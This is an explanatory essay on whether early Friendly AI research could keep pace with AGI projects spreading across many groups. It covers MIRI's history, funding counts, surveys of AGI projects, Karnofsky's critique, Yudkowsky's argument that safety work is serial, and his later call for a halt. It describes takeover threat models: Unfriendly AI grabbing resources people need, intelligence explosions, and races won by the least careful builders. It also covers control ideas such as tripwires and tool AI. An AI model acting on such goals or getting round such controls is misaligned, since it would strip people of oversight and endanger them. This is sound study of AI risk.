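# Whether Friendly AI research can keep pace with the spread of AI development across many groups

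## Friendly AI research and the organisations behind it in the early 2010s

Friendly AI research was the early form of what people now call alignment research, the attempt to work out how to build very capable artificial intelligence whose goals stay good for humanity. Far more people have always worked on making AI more capable than on making advanced AI safe, and knowledge of how to make it more capable spreads from group to group. If the safety work needs a certain number of years, and any one of the other groups could cut those years short by building a dangerous system, then each group that joins them shortens, on average, the time left. Around 2010, a small circle of researchers, donors and critics began to argue about whether safety research could keep pace under those conditions.

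### Friendly AI, Unfriendly AI and the first machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, coined the term "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), "Friendly" with a capital F means benevolent. It describes a system's goals and how well they last as the system becomes more capable, not its manners. An Unfriendly AI is any advanced AI whose makers have not solved the problem of giving it benevolent goals that last, whatever they meant it to do. A well-meaning team that gets the goals slightly wrong has still built one, and Yudkowsky's circle expected this to be the normal result.

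The worry is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and contrasts it with Deep Blue, which could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. Writers on safety usually mean something stronger, a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do.

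The third term is the intelligence explosion, and it comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine able to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities. So the machine could design a better machine, the better machine could do the same again, and human ability would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky quotes the passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and stops there, and so does MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Good's own sentence goes on. The *Timeline of AI safety* gives the rest: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Friendly AI research is, more or less, research on that condition. (Good was in a hurry all the same. Among the quotations from Good that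 organism.earth collects is the remark that human survival depends on building such a machine early.)

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, give two reasons to expect a sudden change of control, which would make the first machine matter much more than the tenth. One is recursive self-improvement, which is Good's loop. The other is computing overhang. If the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write while computers keep getting cheaper, then by the time someone writes it there will already be enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies, many of them faster than human minds. Either route could leave people with no more bargaining power than chimpanzees have with humans.

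Proponents of Friendly AI research thought that powerful machines would not tend to have decent goals. A system pursuing almost any goal does better with more resources, including resources that people need to live. The Singularity Institute, the charity that Yudkowsky co-founded, saw the danger in this indifference to people and dismissed robot rebellion as science fiction. Yudkowsky (2008) made the same case to a wider academic readership in a chapter of the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, rejected the argument but gave the most compact version of it in a 2012 critique of the institute. In his summary, someone may build an AGI within 20 to 100 years; it will try to maximise some measure of success; nobody will be able to stop it; and the measure will be the wrong one unless its designers take great care, because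 the things humans value are a tiny part of what a machine could pursue.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that one team's success in confining a human-level AI would only delay the danger. That team would probably have rivals close behind, who might be less careful, and governments racing for the advantage would reward speed over safety. On this view, someone must have a working theory of Friendliness before the least careful capable group builds such an AI. Yudkowsky thought that much of the theory would have to be developed step by step, so late funding could not speed it up.

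The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that an intelligence explosion would be fast. If ability grows over decades, with many systems at similar levels, no single machine need be decisive, and people can correct mistakes as they go. The Singularity Institute did not claim to know when an explosion would come, but it suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, not just faster computers. If so, that insight may take a long time to arrive, but a group without a large budget might be the one to have it.

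### The institutes

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Until 2006, its stated purpose on US tax forms was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. The first organisation devoted to AGI safety therefore initially hoped to build AGI itself. The institute softened this wording in 2007, and by 2011 its mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". The main funders of this early community were the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

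The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists theoretical papers, a conference and a website among the institute's achievements. The papers are *Creating Friendly AI*; *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes that a machine should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer; and *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), on how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. The conference was the yearly Singularity Summit, with about 1,000 attendees, and the website was LessWrong, which covered rationality and had over 100,000 visitors a month. The conference and website reached far more people than the papers, and critics would soon ask whether they had displaced the theoretical work.

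In 2013 the institute sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It now concentrated on mathematics. In a strategy conversation that October, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), MIRI's staff describe workshops for outside mathematicians and work on probabilistic metamathematics, roughly the problem of how a formal system can assign probabilities to statements about its own truth. Thirteen years after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky's next job was to write down a set of open problems in Friendly AI as fast as possible, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook. Some of the output was more accessible, such as Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), which sorts the proposals then in circulation into things society could do, external constraints on an AGI, and designs that would make it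 safe from within.

The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It studied AI as one of several large risks, and worked more on strategy and philosophy than on engineering. Its members wrote about confining question-answering AIs, and in 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument to a general audience. The much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, also active by 2012, studied strategy and policy. Its most useful work for this subject is a pair of surveys of who was trying to build AGI.

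A second wave of organisations began with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started at Cambridge in 2013 to study human extinction. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed there in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 and led from Boston by the physicist Max Tegmark, had an unusually large effect for a volunteer organisation. It held a conference in Puerto Rico, published an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI, and distributed a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that over 300 research teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million between them. The number of applicants is good evidence that a shortage of money, and not only of interested scientists, was holding the field back. However, the call for proposals covered topics from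 liability law to labour forecasting, and a call that broad will attract people whose work has little to do with AGI.

The letter's signatories included Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the founders of the AGI company DeepMind. GiveWell could not tell how many of them thought they were endorsing research on loss of control in particular.

### What half a million dollars would have bought

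In its August 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute called itself "the only organization dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence". This is defensible if the stress is on "dedicated", since the Oxford institute was already six years old but divided its attention among many dangers. The Singularity Institute meant the claim as a credential, but it also shows how little anyone was doing about these risks.

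If fundraising stayed flat, the institute planned for Yudkowsky to finish some popular books on rationality and then return to Friendly AI research. It would also add four to eight people to its programme of unpaid or part-time associates and redesign its website. If fundraising rose by $500,000 and stayed at that level, the institute would hire two more full-time researchers. The extra money would also help pay for a two-week summer programme for mathematics and computing prodigies, large prizes for solved problems, visits by professors on sabbatical, and workshops. The institute was the only organisation dedicated to Friendly AI research, and its whole budget for 2009 had been $541,080, slightly more than the increase it needed to hire the two researchers.

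It is less clear what the new people would have worked on. The first item under the institute's research strategy is to "clarify the open problems", and most of the remaining pages concern recruitment, publicity, donors and governance. If the institute believes it is in a race but must first find out what the problems are, it has much work ahead. Its defenders could fairly answer that finding the right questions is often the slowest part of a new science.

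### The money, 2014 to 2016

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts, Sebastian Farquhar tried to add up all that organisations spent on reducing extreme risk from machine superintelligence. His total for 2014 was $1.75 million, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The total rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme of this kind.

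The number of people grew less. MIRI, still the largest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind was probably second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. Farquhar estimated that OpenAI and Google Brain each had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. The upper estimates add up to about fourteen people across the four groups.

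Higher salaries also account for some of the growth in spending. Several important researchers moved from charities and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI in these years. Farquhar estimated the cost of company researchers at roughly $300,000 each and pointed out that such a move could raise a person's recorded cost about tenfold without a comparable change in their work. Spending on strategy and policy, where this effect is smaller, grew by only about 20% in 2016.

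The count covers only people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety. It omits computer scientists who, for other reasons, were proving programs correct, auditing algorithms or making models easier to interpret, as well as anyone working on near-term AI policy. Farquhar left these groups out because it was hard to judge their relevance or find their budgets. If much of their work turns out to help with AGI, the true effort was several times larger. On the other hand, the totals include outreach and rationality training, which contribute at best indirectly to making a machine safe. The company figures come from conversations, and the timing of the Future of Life Institute's grants is based on an assumed schedule. The safest conclusion is that the field spent single-digit millions and was growing quickly from almost nothing.

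No comparable total exists for work on AGI, because companies do not separate it from the rest of their AI research, but individual deals show the rough proportions. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a price that press reports put at $400 million or more, over 200 times that year's entire spending on safety. At the end of 2015 the backers of OpenAI pledged $1 billion, although they expected to spend only a small part of it in the first few years. A purchase price and a pledge are not directly comparable to yearly budgets, but even a tenth of either would have been far more than the safety field spent in a year.

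### The groups trying to build AGI

DeepMind, in London, was the best-funded of the groups that openly aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenCog, by contrast, was an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel, and anyone could download and extend its code. AGI work might spread through funding, as at DeepMind, or through published code, as with OpenCog.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute made the first systematic attempt to count artificial general intelligence projects. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), he searched papers, conference proceedings, project websites and the press, and found 45 projects with a presence in 30 countries. According to the institute's summary, the three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic effort in Lausanne. Three years later, Fitzgerald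 and colleagues repeated the survey and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

The apparent growth of 60% in three years came largely from a broader search. The second search also covered Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers publish code, and many of the projects it found had already existed at the time of the first. Fitzgerald and colleagues corrected the earlier figure to at least 70 projects active in 2017. By 2020, thirteen of those had stopped and fifteen new ones had begun. The table shows the three sets of projects under the same coding rules.

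| | The 45 projects found in 2017 | All projects now known for 2017 | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries with a presence | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| In private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| With openly available code | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |

The surveys show a shift in AGI projects from universities to private companies. Academic projects often ended because the professor retired or took another job. The surveys give almost no evidence that the total number of projects was rising each year, at least between 2017 and 2020.

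The number of projects is a crude measure of competition. A hobbyist's GitHub repository counts the same as DeepMind, though the largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. In the Friendly AI argument, the danger comes from groups that could succeed, and there were few of those in 2020. But 33 of the 72 projects published their code, so more people could take up the work than a list of projects would suggest. Six projects that were active in 2017 had no public presence at the time, and Fitzgerald and colleagues guess that a similar number had none in 2020. A safety group estimating how much time it had therefore could not be sure it knew of all its competitors.

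Of the 72 projects, only 18 had some dedicated safety effort. Another 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, 4 dismissed it, and there was no public evidence either way for the other 38. Some of those 38 may have cared about safety in private, but a project with a serious safety programme has good reason to mention it. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found shared staff, shared parent organisations and joint work, including safety research between DeepMind and OpenAI. They took this as a sign that the field was less of a race than writers on AI risk usually assume.

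### The charge of weak research

If one small institute was doing most of the safety work, its quality mattered a great deal, and many people doubted it. In a June 2010 post for GiveWell (GiveWell, 2010), Karnofsky called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that so many people laughed at the subject, but said the Singularity Institute was not a strong choice for donors. His notes from an interview with its staff in February 2011 (Karnofsky, 2011) help to explain why. Asked to list everything the institute was doing, the staff began with a plan by its president, Michael Vassar, to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on topics such as diet.

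The timing of the research was already in dispute. In a 2011 conversation with Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it strayed from expected behaviour. Tallinn conceded that nobody knew when such tools would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this uncertainty was exactly his issue.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the institute as a research fellow in September 2011, became its director late that year and invited questions from LessWrong readers, who were friendly but blunt. One asked what the institute would tell a mathematician of Terence Tao's ability to do if he offered to work on Friendly AI full time for free. The same reader wrote that essentially no academics believed the institute was producing high-quality research. Another observed that Yudkowsky's years of blogging, partly intended as recruitment,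 had not yet brought the institute a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. The replies named some academics who valued the work, but acknowledged that they were a minority. One was the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought well of the decision theory but regretted that the institute had not done more to present it to specialists.

Karnofsky's long critique followed in May 2012. In the part about the organisation, he wrote that it had few publications per person and no impressive endorsements. He also thought it believed its staff were more rational than other people, though no achievement seemed to justify this, and that it was reluctant to test itself on anything with a clear result. He brought up a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

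The rest goes to the theory, and three of Karnofsky's points bear on whether Friendly AI research could have done its job even with time and money:

- Suppose the institute had a formal argument that its AGI was Friendly, and a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked it. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster on switching it on above 90%, because complex plans that nobody has tried out usually fail.
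- Most software is a tool. Google Maps scores the possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. An AGI that worked this way would be much safer than an agent that carries out its own plans, and it could help people to solve the Friendliness problem. The institute had hardly discussed the option.
- AI would probably change so much before AGI arrived that theory written in 2012 would be beside the point. Karnofsky compared it to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

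He also anticipated the reply that rival teams would build agents anyway, to gain power before the others did. He accepted that they might, but answered that a programmer in that much of a hurry would not use a theory of Friendliness either, since it would slow the project down. The remedy in that case is security against reckless builders. This may be the critique's most important point about keeping pace, because it distinguishes having a safety method from getting the least careful group to adopt it.

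The institute took the organisational criticism in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* well. Muehlhauser read a draft and said that the complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had failed to answer in clear writing. In the comments under the published critique, he described reforms: consolidated bank accounts with several people checking them, a donor database, and a strategic plan. When he first telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He noted that some of these fixes cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as Ben Goertzel's research on AGI. The institute had funded that research despite fearing a race to build AGI. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. Muehlhauser defended the thin research record by arguing that a real Friendly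 AI team needed at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, so the institute had first had to build an audience that could supply both.

They conceded less on the theory. Yudkowsky did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer, but he thought that getting the mathematics of a very capable system right is about as hard whether its designers call it a tool or an agent. A systems administrator in the same thread made the more practical objection that administrators start with scripts that only answer questions, then let them act on their own once the answers are reliable, because approving every step is tedious. Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent. The last two objections are hard to answer with a design alone, and both get stronger as the number of developers grows.

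Karnofsky's third objection has held up best. Farquhar noted that MIRI's 2014 technical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind the progress at DeepMind and later OpenAI. The field's largest group had seven fellows, so the field could not cover every approach, and it focused on the mathematics of idealised agents. The early institutes' lasting contributions were stating the problem and drawing people to it.

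Karnofsky's organisation, GiveWell, came to support the cause, though with reservations about MIRI. By August 2015 it judged the risks plausible enough to prepare for, but warned that others might do the important work later and make early efforts redundant. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, made AI safety a focus in 2016. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, then one of the three largest projects on Baum's list of groups trying to build AGI.

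## The case that safety research will come too late

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives reasons to think that money mostly does not speed up research on Friendly AI (FAI). If so, grants can do little to bring a safety theory forward. Yudkowsky described a race between Friendly and Unfriendly AI and argued that the unfriendly kind "parallelizes better". Many people can build it at once, each working on a separate piece, whereas Friendliness probably needs a long chain of insights, each depending on the last. He reluctantly concluded that if AI is a race of this kind, slower economic growth is probably good news.

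### The premises

The argument has five premises. Yudkowsky never set them out in one place, and the strongest version also draws on his 2008 chapter and a 2010 Singularity Institute paper.

Safe AI takes more work to build than AI that need not be safe. A team building a Friendly machine has to solve every problem that other AI projects face, plus at least two more. One is stable self-improvement. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes a machine that makes a million successive changes to its own code without a single catastrophic effect. Even if each change had only an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63%. The other problem is goal transfer, which means getting what people value into the machine. People cannot work out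 their own values by introspection. Even if they could, it would be a mistake to fix the values of one period permanently, since an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The makers of an Unfriendly AI can skip both problems and may not know they exist.

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that the gap might widen because engineers cannot add Friendliness to a finished design, and the most powerful techniques of the day seemed a bad basis for it. Neural networks were one example, because nobody can see how they reach their decisions. He feared that the field would develop mature, public methods that were good for building AI but useless for building Friendly AI, so safety researchers would have to redo thirty years of work. Neural networks did become the basis of nearly all capable AI, but whether they are as unsuitable as he thought is still in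 dispute.

The second premise is that the extra work is serial. Hiring more mathematicians does not help to prove a theorem that depends on a definition nobody has found yet. This premise has the least support. Yudkowsky presented it as an impression, writing that Friendly AI work "seems like it would be mathier and more insight-based", and in 2013 hardly anyone had done enough of the work to know whether he was right.

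Capability work, on the other hand, is easier to divide and gains more from raw computing power. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter called knb explained why computing power favours capability work. Somebody has to understand the whole system to be confident that it will keep its makers' values, which favours clean and simple designs. A builder who does not need that confidence can combine parts that nobody fully understands and use massive hardware to make up for the lack of theory. Yudkowsky had joked about this in 2008 with a variant of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Every eighteen months, he wrote, "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point". Taken literally, the threshold would fall from 145 to 130 in 22.5 years, and the share of people above it would rise from about one in 740 to one in 44.

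A group that publishes a method, or loses a researcher to a rival, cannot take the method back, so the number of groups able to build a given system tends to rise. Slower spread reduces this problem but does not reverse it. Yudkowsky and colleagues did not expect a treaty to stop it, because AI offered such large benefits, and such an advantage over competitors, that a restrictive global agreement would be hard to enforce. Safety research can leak in the same way. When a commenter asked how more of the work on Friendly AI could be done in parallel, Yudkowsky could think of one arrangement, a government project with thousands of researchers and the secrecy of a codebreaking agency, to keep its discoveries from helping others build Unfriendly AI. He usually considered this politically impossible, and he was not sure that even this would shorten the part of the work that has to be done in sequence.

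Finally, one careless group is enough to cause a catastrophe. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared the situation to dealing cards from a deck one at a time until somebody turns up the ace of clubs. Laws that most developers obey work well when a single offender can do only limited damage, but not when one can destroy everything. The argument still allows for success, because a Friendly machine that reached the decisive level first could protect people from later ones. Somebody would need to get Friendliness right only once, but on the first try, and before any other group built to a lower standard. The 2010 paper already warned of an arms race won by the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed, which later writers modeled formally.

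### A worked example

Suppose that safety research takes ten successive two-year steps, however many people work on it, so the theory is ready in year 20. Suppose also that building AGI takes 200 person-years of work that divides perfectly among researchers, and that every capability group has five researchers. One group would need 40 years, so the safety theory would be ready 20 years before AGI.

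Capability research finishes sooner if more groups join and share everything they find. Two groups with ten researchers between them finish in year 20, the same year as the safety team. Four groups finish in year 10, when the safety team has completed five of its ten steps. A larger safety budget makes no difference, by assumption. If cheaper computers replace half of the human work on capability, two groups finish in year 10 instead of year 20.

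If the groups keep their results to themselves, each has to do all 200 person-years of work alone. Identical groups would then all finish in year 40, after the safety team, however many there are. The number of groups matters again if they differ. Suppose each has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding an approach that needs only 75 person-years, which would let it finish in year 15. A single group will probably not beat the safety team, but with seven groups it is slightly more likely than not that at least one will.

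| Capability groups | AGI arrives if they share | Safety steps done by then | AGI arrives if identical groups do not share | Chance that a secretive group finishes in year 15, if each has a one-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 40 | All 10, with 20 years to spare | Year 40 | 10% |
| 2 | Year 20 | All 10, just in time | Year 40 | 19% |
| 4 | Year 10 | 5 | Year 40 | 34% |
| 10 | Year 4 | 2 | Year 40 | 65% |
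| 20 | Year 2 | 1 | Year 40 | 88% |

With these numbers, sharing does much more harm than rivalry. Three groups that share are certain to beat the safety team, while it takes about seven secretive groups before at least one is more likely than not to beat it. The last column also applies to carelessness. If each of ten groups has a one-in-ten chance of switching on an unsafe system when it could have waited, the chance that at least one does so is about two in three.

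In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky wished for worlds in which Unfriendly AI would by default arrive in 2055 instead of 2035. In the example, those twenty years allow ten more steps, enough to complete the whole theory. Slower economic growth might provide the extra time because it means fewer AI researchers, less hardware and less money for large projects. Safety research would lose money too, but work that must be done in sequence depends less on money. He expected the objection that a richer world would fund more Friendly AI work and produce more geniuses to do it, but such a world would also add money and geniuses to AI work in general, where, on his premises, extra people help more.

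He asked whether a good person should seize chances to help economic growth or pass them up. The question was partly about himself, because he had ideas for raising a country's growth, such as a network of driverless electric cars, and felt inhibited about publishing them. He did not propose sabotaging the economy, which he thought risky and nearly useless. He was more confident about hardware than about growth. When asked about a world where computers improved by only 4 or 5% a year, he thought it would have a much higher chance of survival, because its researchers would have to make do with weak machines and better algorithms.

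### How serial the work is

Vaniver, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, suspected that people might think their own work is unusually serial because they see all of its dependencies but few of those in other people's work. As a test, Vaniver suggested asking whether it would be better to have two copies of a researcher for six months or one researcher for a year. If one researcher is better for Friendly AI but two copies are better for ordinary AI, the next question is what actually differs between the fields. Nobody in the discussion gave a detailed answer.

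Institutions can also make serial work easier to divide. In the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, owencb gave the example of peer review, observing that it has helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly, although their work looks as serial as any. Peer review lets people build on a result without rechecking all of it themselves. They still have to wait for the result, so peer review probably shortens the chain without removing it. That could still matter a great deal. If half of the ten steps in the example could run alongside the other half, the theory would be ready in year 10, and it would take more than four sharing groups to beat it instead of more than two.

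Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, accepted the distinction between serial and parallel work but denied that economic growth favours parallel work. Unless the population also grows, a richer economy has about the same number of researchers, and each gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, and each researcher gets further before retiring and being replaced by a beginner. In her view, growth should therefore help projects that are hard to divide among researchers.

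Suppose, in the example, that growth doubles what every researcher can do in a year. A safety step takes one year instead of two, a capability group does ten person-years of work a year, and both sides finish in half the time, in the same order. Grace's point about beginners would then give safety a slight advantage.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who later led alignment work at OpenAI, agreed with Grace and thought Yudkowsky had the direction of this effect wrong. Yudkowsky had guessed that Christiano would disagree with her, and replied that he was beginning to wonder whether they were "wildly at skew angles". Grace's argument is strong where growth gives researchers better tools or frees hours now spent on other things. It is weaker if progress is held up waiting for somebody to have an idea, and Grace allowed that growth might speed up many activities without speeding up thought.

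Yudkowsky had put stable self-improvement ahead of goal transfer. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, thought goal transfer might be the harder problem and stable self-improvement might not need a solution at all. He suggested that the first Friendly AI might know, as people do, that it could not safely rewrite itself a million times. It could instead design a successor from scratch and pass its values on, and this might happen only a few times. If so, the mathematics of self-modification would matter less than the theory of how to transfer values.

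This affects what safety researchers should work on more than it affects their chances of finishing. Wei Dai considered goal transfer more philosophical than technical, and the world has much more untapped technical talent that might move into the field than philosophical talent. He also pointed out that work on goal transfer is less useful to people building Unfriendly AI, which is an advantage when results leak.

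### What slowing down would change

The simplest objection to the conclusion about growth, from a commenter called mwengler, is that if a slower economy leaves the proportions of work unchanged, the same side wins, only later. In the example, this is true if everything happens at half speed, including thought, but not if slower growth means half as many researchers on each side. Four sharing groups would then take 20 years instead of 10, while the safety team would still take 20, so it would tie instead of losing. The objection therefore depends on whether safety work is serial, meaning that having fewer researchers doesn't slow it down.

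Wei Dai had a different reason to prefer slow growth, one that does not depend on the serial premise. He supposed that Unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI 2,000, and that the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. If those rates stay constant, Unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. In either case, only 100 of the 2,000 units of Friendly AI work are done by then, so mwengler is right that growth alone does not change which kind of AI arrives first. But without growth, there are 100 years rather than about 35 in which something might change the proportions.

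Yudkowsky added that if anything did change them, the change would probably come from the effective altruism and rationalist movements, which were growing faster than the economy. owencb replied that this was the strongest single argument that economic growth might currently be bad. The argument assumes that the movements do not speed up as much as the economy does, which owencb thought likely but was not very sure of.

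He also argued the other side, that economic growth might raise safety's share of the work, because safety research is a luxury in the short term and prosperous societies spend proportionally more on luxuries. Besides, Yudkowsky wrote as if the few people then working on Friendly AI would do a good part of all the safety research ever done. If many more were going to join before AGI arrived, the field's growth rate would matter more than the years available to its founders. It seems a better guess that a new field would attract many more people, and this weakens the case for slow economic growth wherever a richer economy would have brought them in sooner.

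Several commenters worried about the political effects of stagnation. Izeinwinter wrote that weak growth radicalises people while billions are still in absolute poverty, and that the world already has the weapons to destroy itself without AI. An anonymous commenter expected voters in a slump to accept more technological risk and listen less to cautious dissenters. Years later, Eli Tyre wrote that he wanted AGI to come from a society with high trust and little scarcity, and that very slow growth might make people bitter and cutthroat.

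Yudkowsky replied to the anonymous commenter that one could just as easily argue the reverse: slow growth makes people take pessimism about technology seriously, and booms make them want to rush ahead with everything. He distrusted long chains of argument from prosperity to good policy, since plenty of rich people in fairly friendly countries already ignored the policies he favoured. He also thought 2013 should be compared with a world that had reached the same level of development in 2003, rather than with the usual poorer and angrier 2013. This answers the worry about poverty better than the worry about slumps, because people in a recession react to becoming poorer as well as to how poor they are.

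Growth may be a poor guide to what happens in AI. A commenter called Kawoomba noted that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other influence can outweigh growth. For instance, a cold war between China and the United States would slow growth but speed up research on technologies with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research spending is that small. The dispute over growth continued in the discussion of *Existential risk and economic growth*, a later post about a mathematical model of the two. A commenter there put Wei Dai's argument to the model's author, and added that the model's graphs covered hundreds of years. Over the first hundred, the period that concerns people worried about AI, the commenter said faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction.

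### Christiano's long conjunction

Christiano's main objection was that five things must all be true for the effect on AI research to be the most important result of economic growth. He did not see how anyone could defend a probability above one half for any of them, and he put the probability that all five are true below 1%. Yudkowsky gave his own odds for the same list.

| Claim | Yudkowsky's odds in favour |
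|---|---|
| 1. The future depends above all on whether the first decisive AI is Friendly | 5 to 1, up to 10 to 1 |
| 2. This will happen quite soon, and relevant work has begun | Not needed |
| 3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | Treated together with claim 4 |
| 4. The main extra difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | 2 to 1, up to 4 to 1, for claims 3 and 4 together |
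| 5. Slightly more growth now has a noticeable effect on how parallel AI work is | 10 to 1 or better |

Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds gives a probability of roughly one half to two thirds. Five independent claims at Christiano's ceiling of one half would have a combined probability of about 3%, so he must have thought some of them much less likely than one half.

Yudkowsky called the method an "unpacking fallacy". He argued that someone can make any event, even the moon landing, look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps, adding unnecessary steps, and leaving out the other routes. Christiano did not accept that this was a fallacy. He argued that a specific route to a specific outcome usually is improbable, and that most events that did happen were unlikely beforehand. He added that any one of a great many other possibilities would make Yudkowsky's story wrong, so the alternatives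 do not form a rival chain of steps.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly because they were estimating different things. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether growth helps or harms, and Christiano was mostly asking how much. Christiano guessed that if the story were true, one year of 1% higher productivity would make the future about 0.002% worse. After allowing for his doubts about the story, he lowered that to 0.00002%. He expected other effects to be far larger. Growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, but it speeds up wars and accidents less and natural disasters not at all. A faster-growing world should therefore have fewer wars before it reaches any given technology.

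Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the intelligence explosion. Christiano thought a very fast one in a single place was unlikely. Even if it happened, he expected better education and public argument to help, since somebody would have to decide whether to run a machine or wait. Yudkowsky asked how faster growth would improve that decision when it would also make the decision come sooner. He added that "jaw-dropping stupidity" usually plays a larger part in history books than it did in Christiano's forecasts.

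Christiano has the stronger argument on growth, where the effect on AI has to pass through the whole economy and Yudkowsky never estimated its size. His objection weakens the argument about the spread of AI much less, because a new AI group adds to capability work directly and the argument doesn't need claim 5. That argument still depends on whether the first decisive machine settles the future and whether safety theory advances as slowly as Yudkowsky thought. Neither of them had much more than judgement to support his view on those two points.

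### From winning the race to stopping it

Yudkowsky's premises have changed little since 2008, but his recommendations have reversed. In the 2008 chapter he sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. One group can speed up a desirable technology by itself. Slowing a dangerous one takes most of the world, which is difficult, and halting it tends to take everybody, which he called impossible. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues reasoned the same way and made Friendly AI the institute's main approach because a treaty would be so hard to enforce. By 2013 he wanted more time but saw no good way to get it.

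In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a 2016 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Yudkowsky imagined what he would do if he could make laws. He would set up a secret project on an island, with pay to match a top hedge fund, where people could work on parts of AGI without each publication bringing the end of the world closer. He did not think any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers, and he saw roughly no hope of the island project happening.

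In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems, which he had once said was impossible. He wanted governments to enforce it, if necessary by bombing a data centre that broke the rules. According to the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his article helped bring the alignment debate to the general public, and a reporter asked President Biden about AI safety at a press briefing. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI now calls for an international halt to the development of AI that surpasses people.

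The newer call for a halt follows from the old premises once somebody gives up hope that safety research will finish in time. If money cannot speed up the theory, and one careless group is enough to cause a disaster, only the deadline can be changed. A halt still needs nearly everyone to cooperate, but it controls hardware, and large data centres are much easier to find than ideas are to track. This approach works only while dangerous systems need large data centres. If computers keep getting cheaper and methods keep improving, as Yudkowsky assumes in his joke about falling IQ points, inspectors would have to look for smaller machines every year.

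## The case that safety can keep pace if it is favoured or given time

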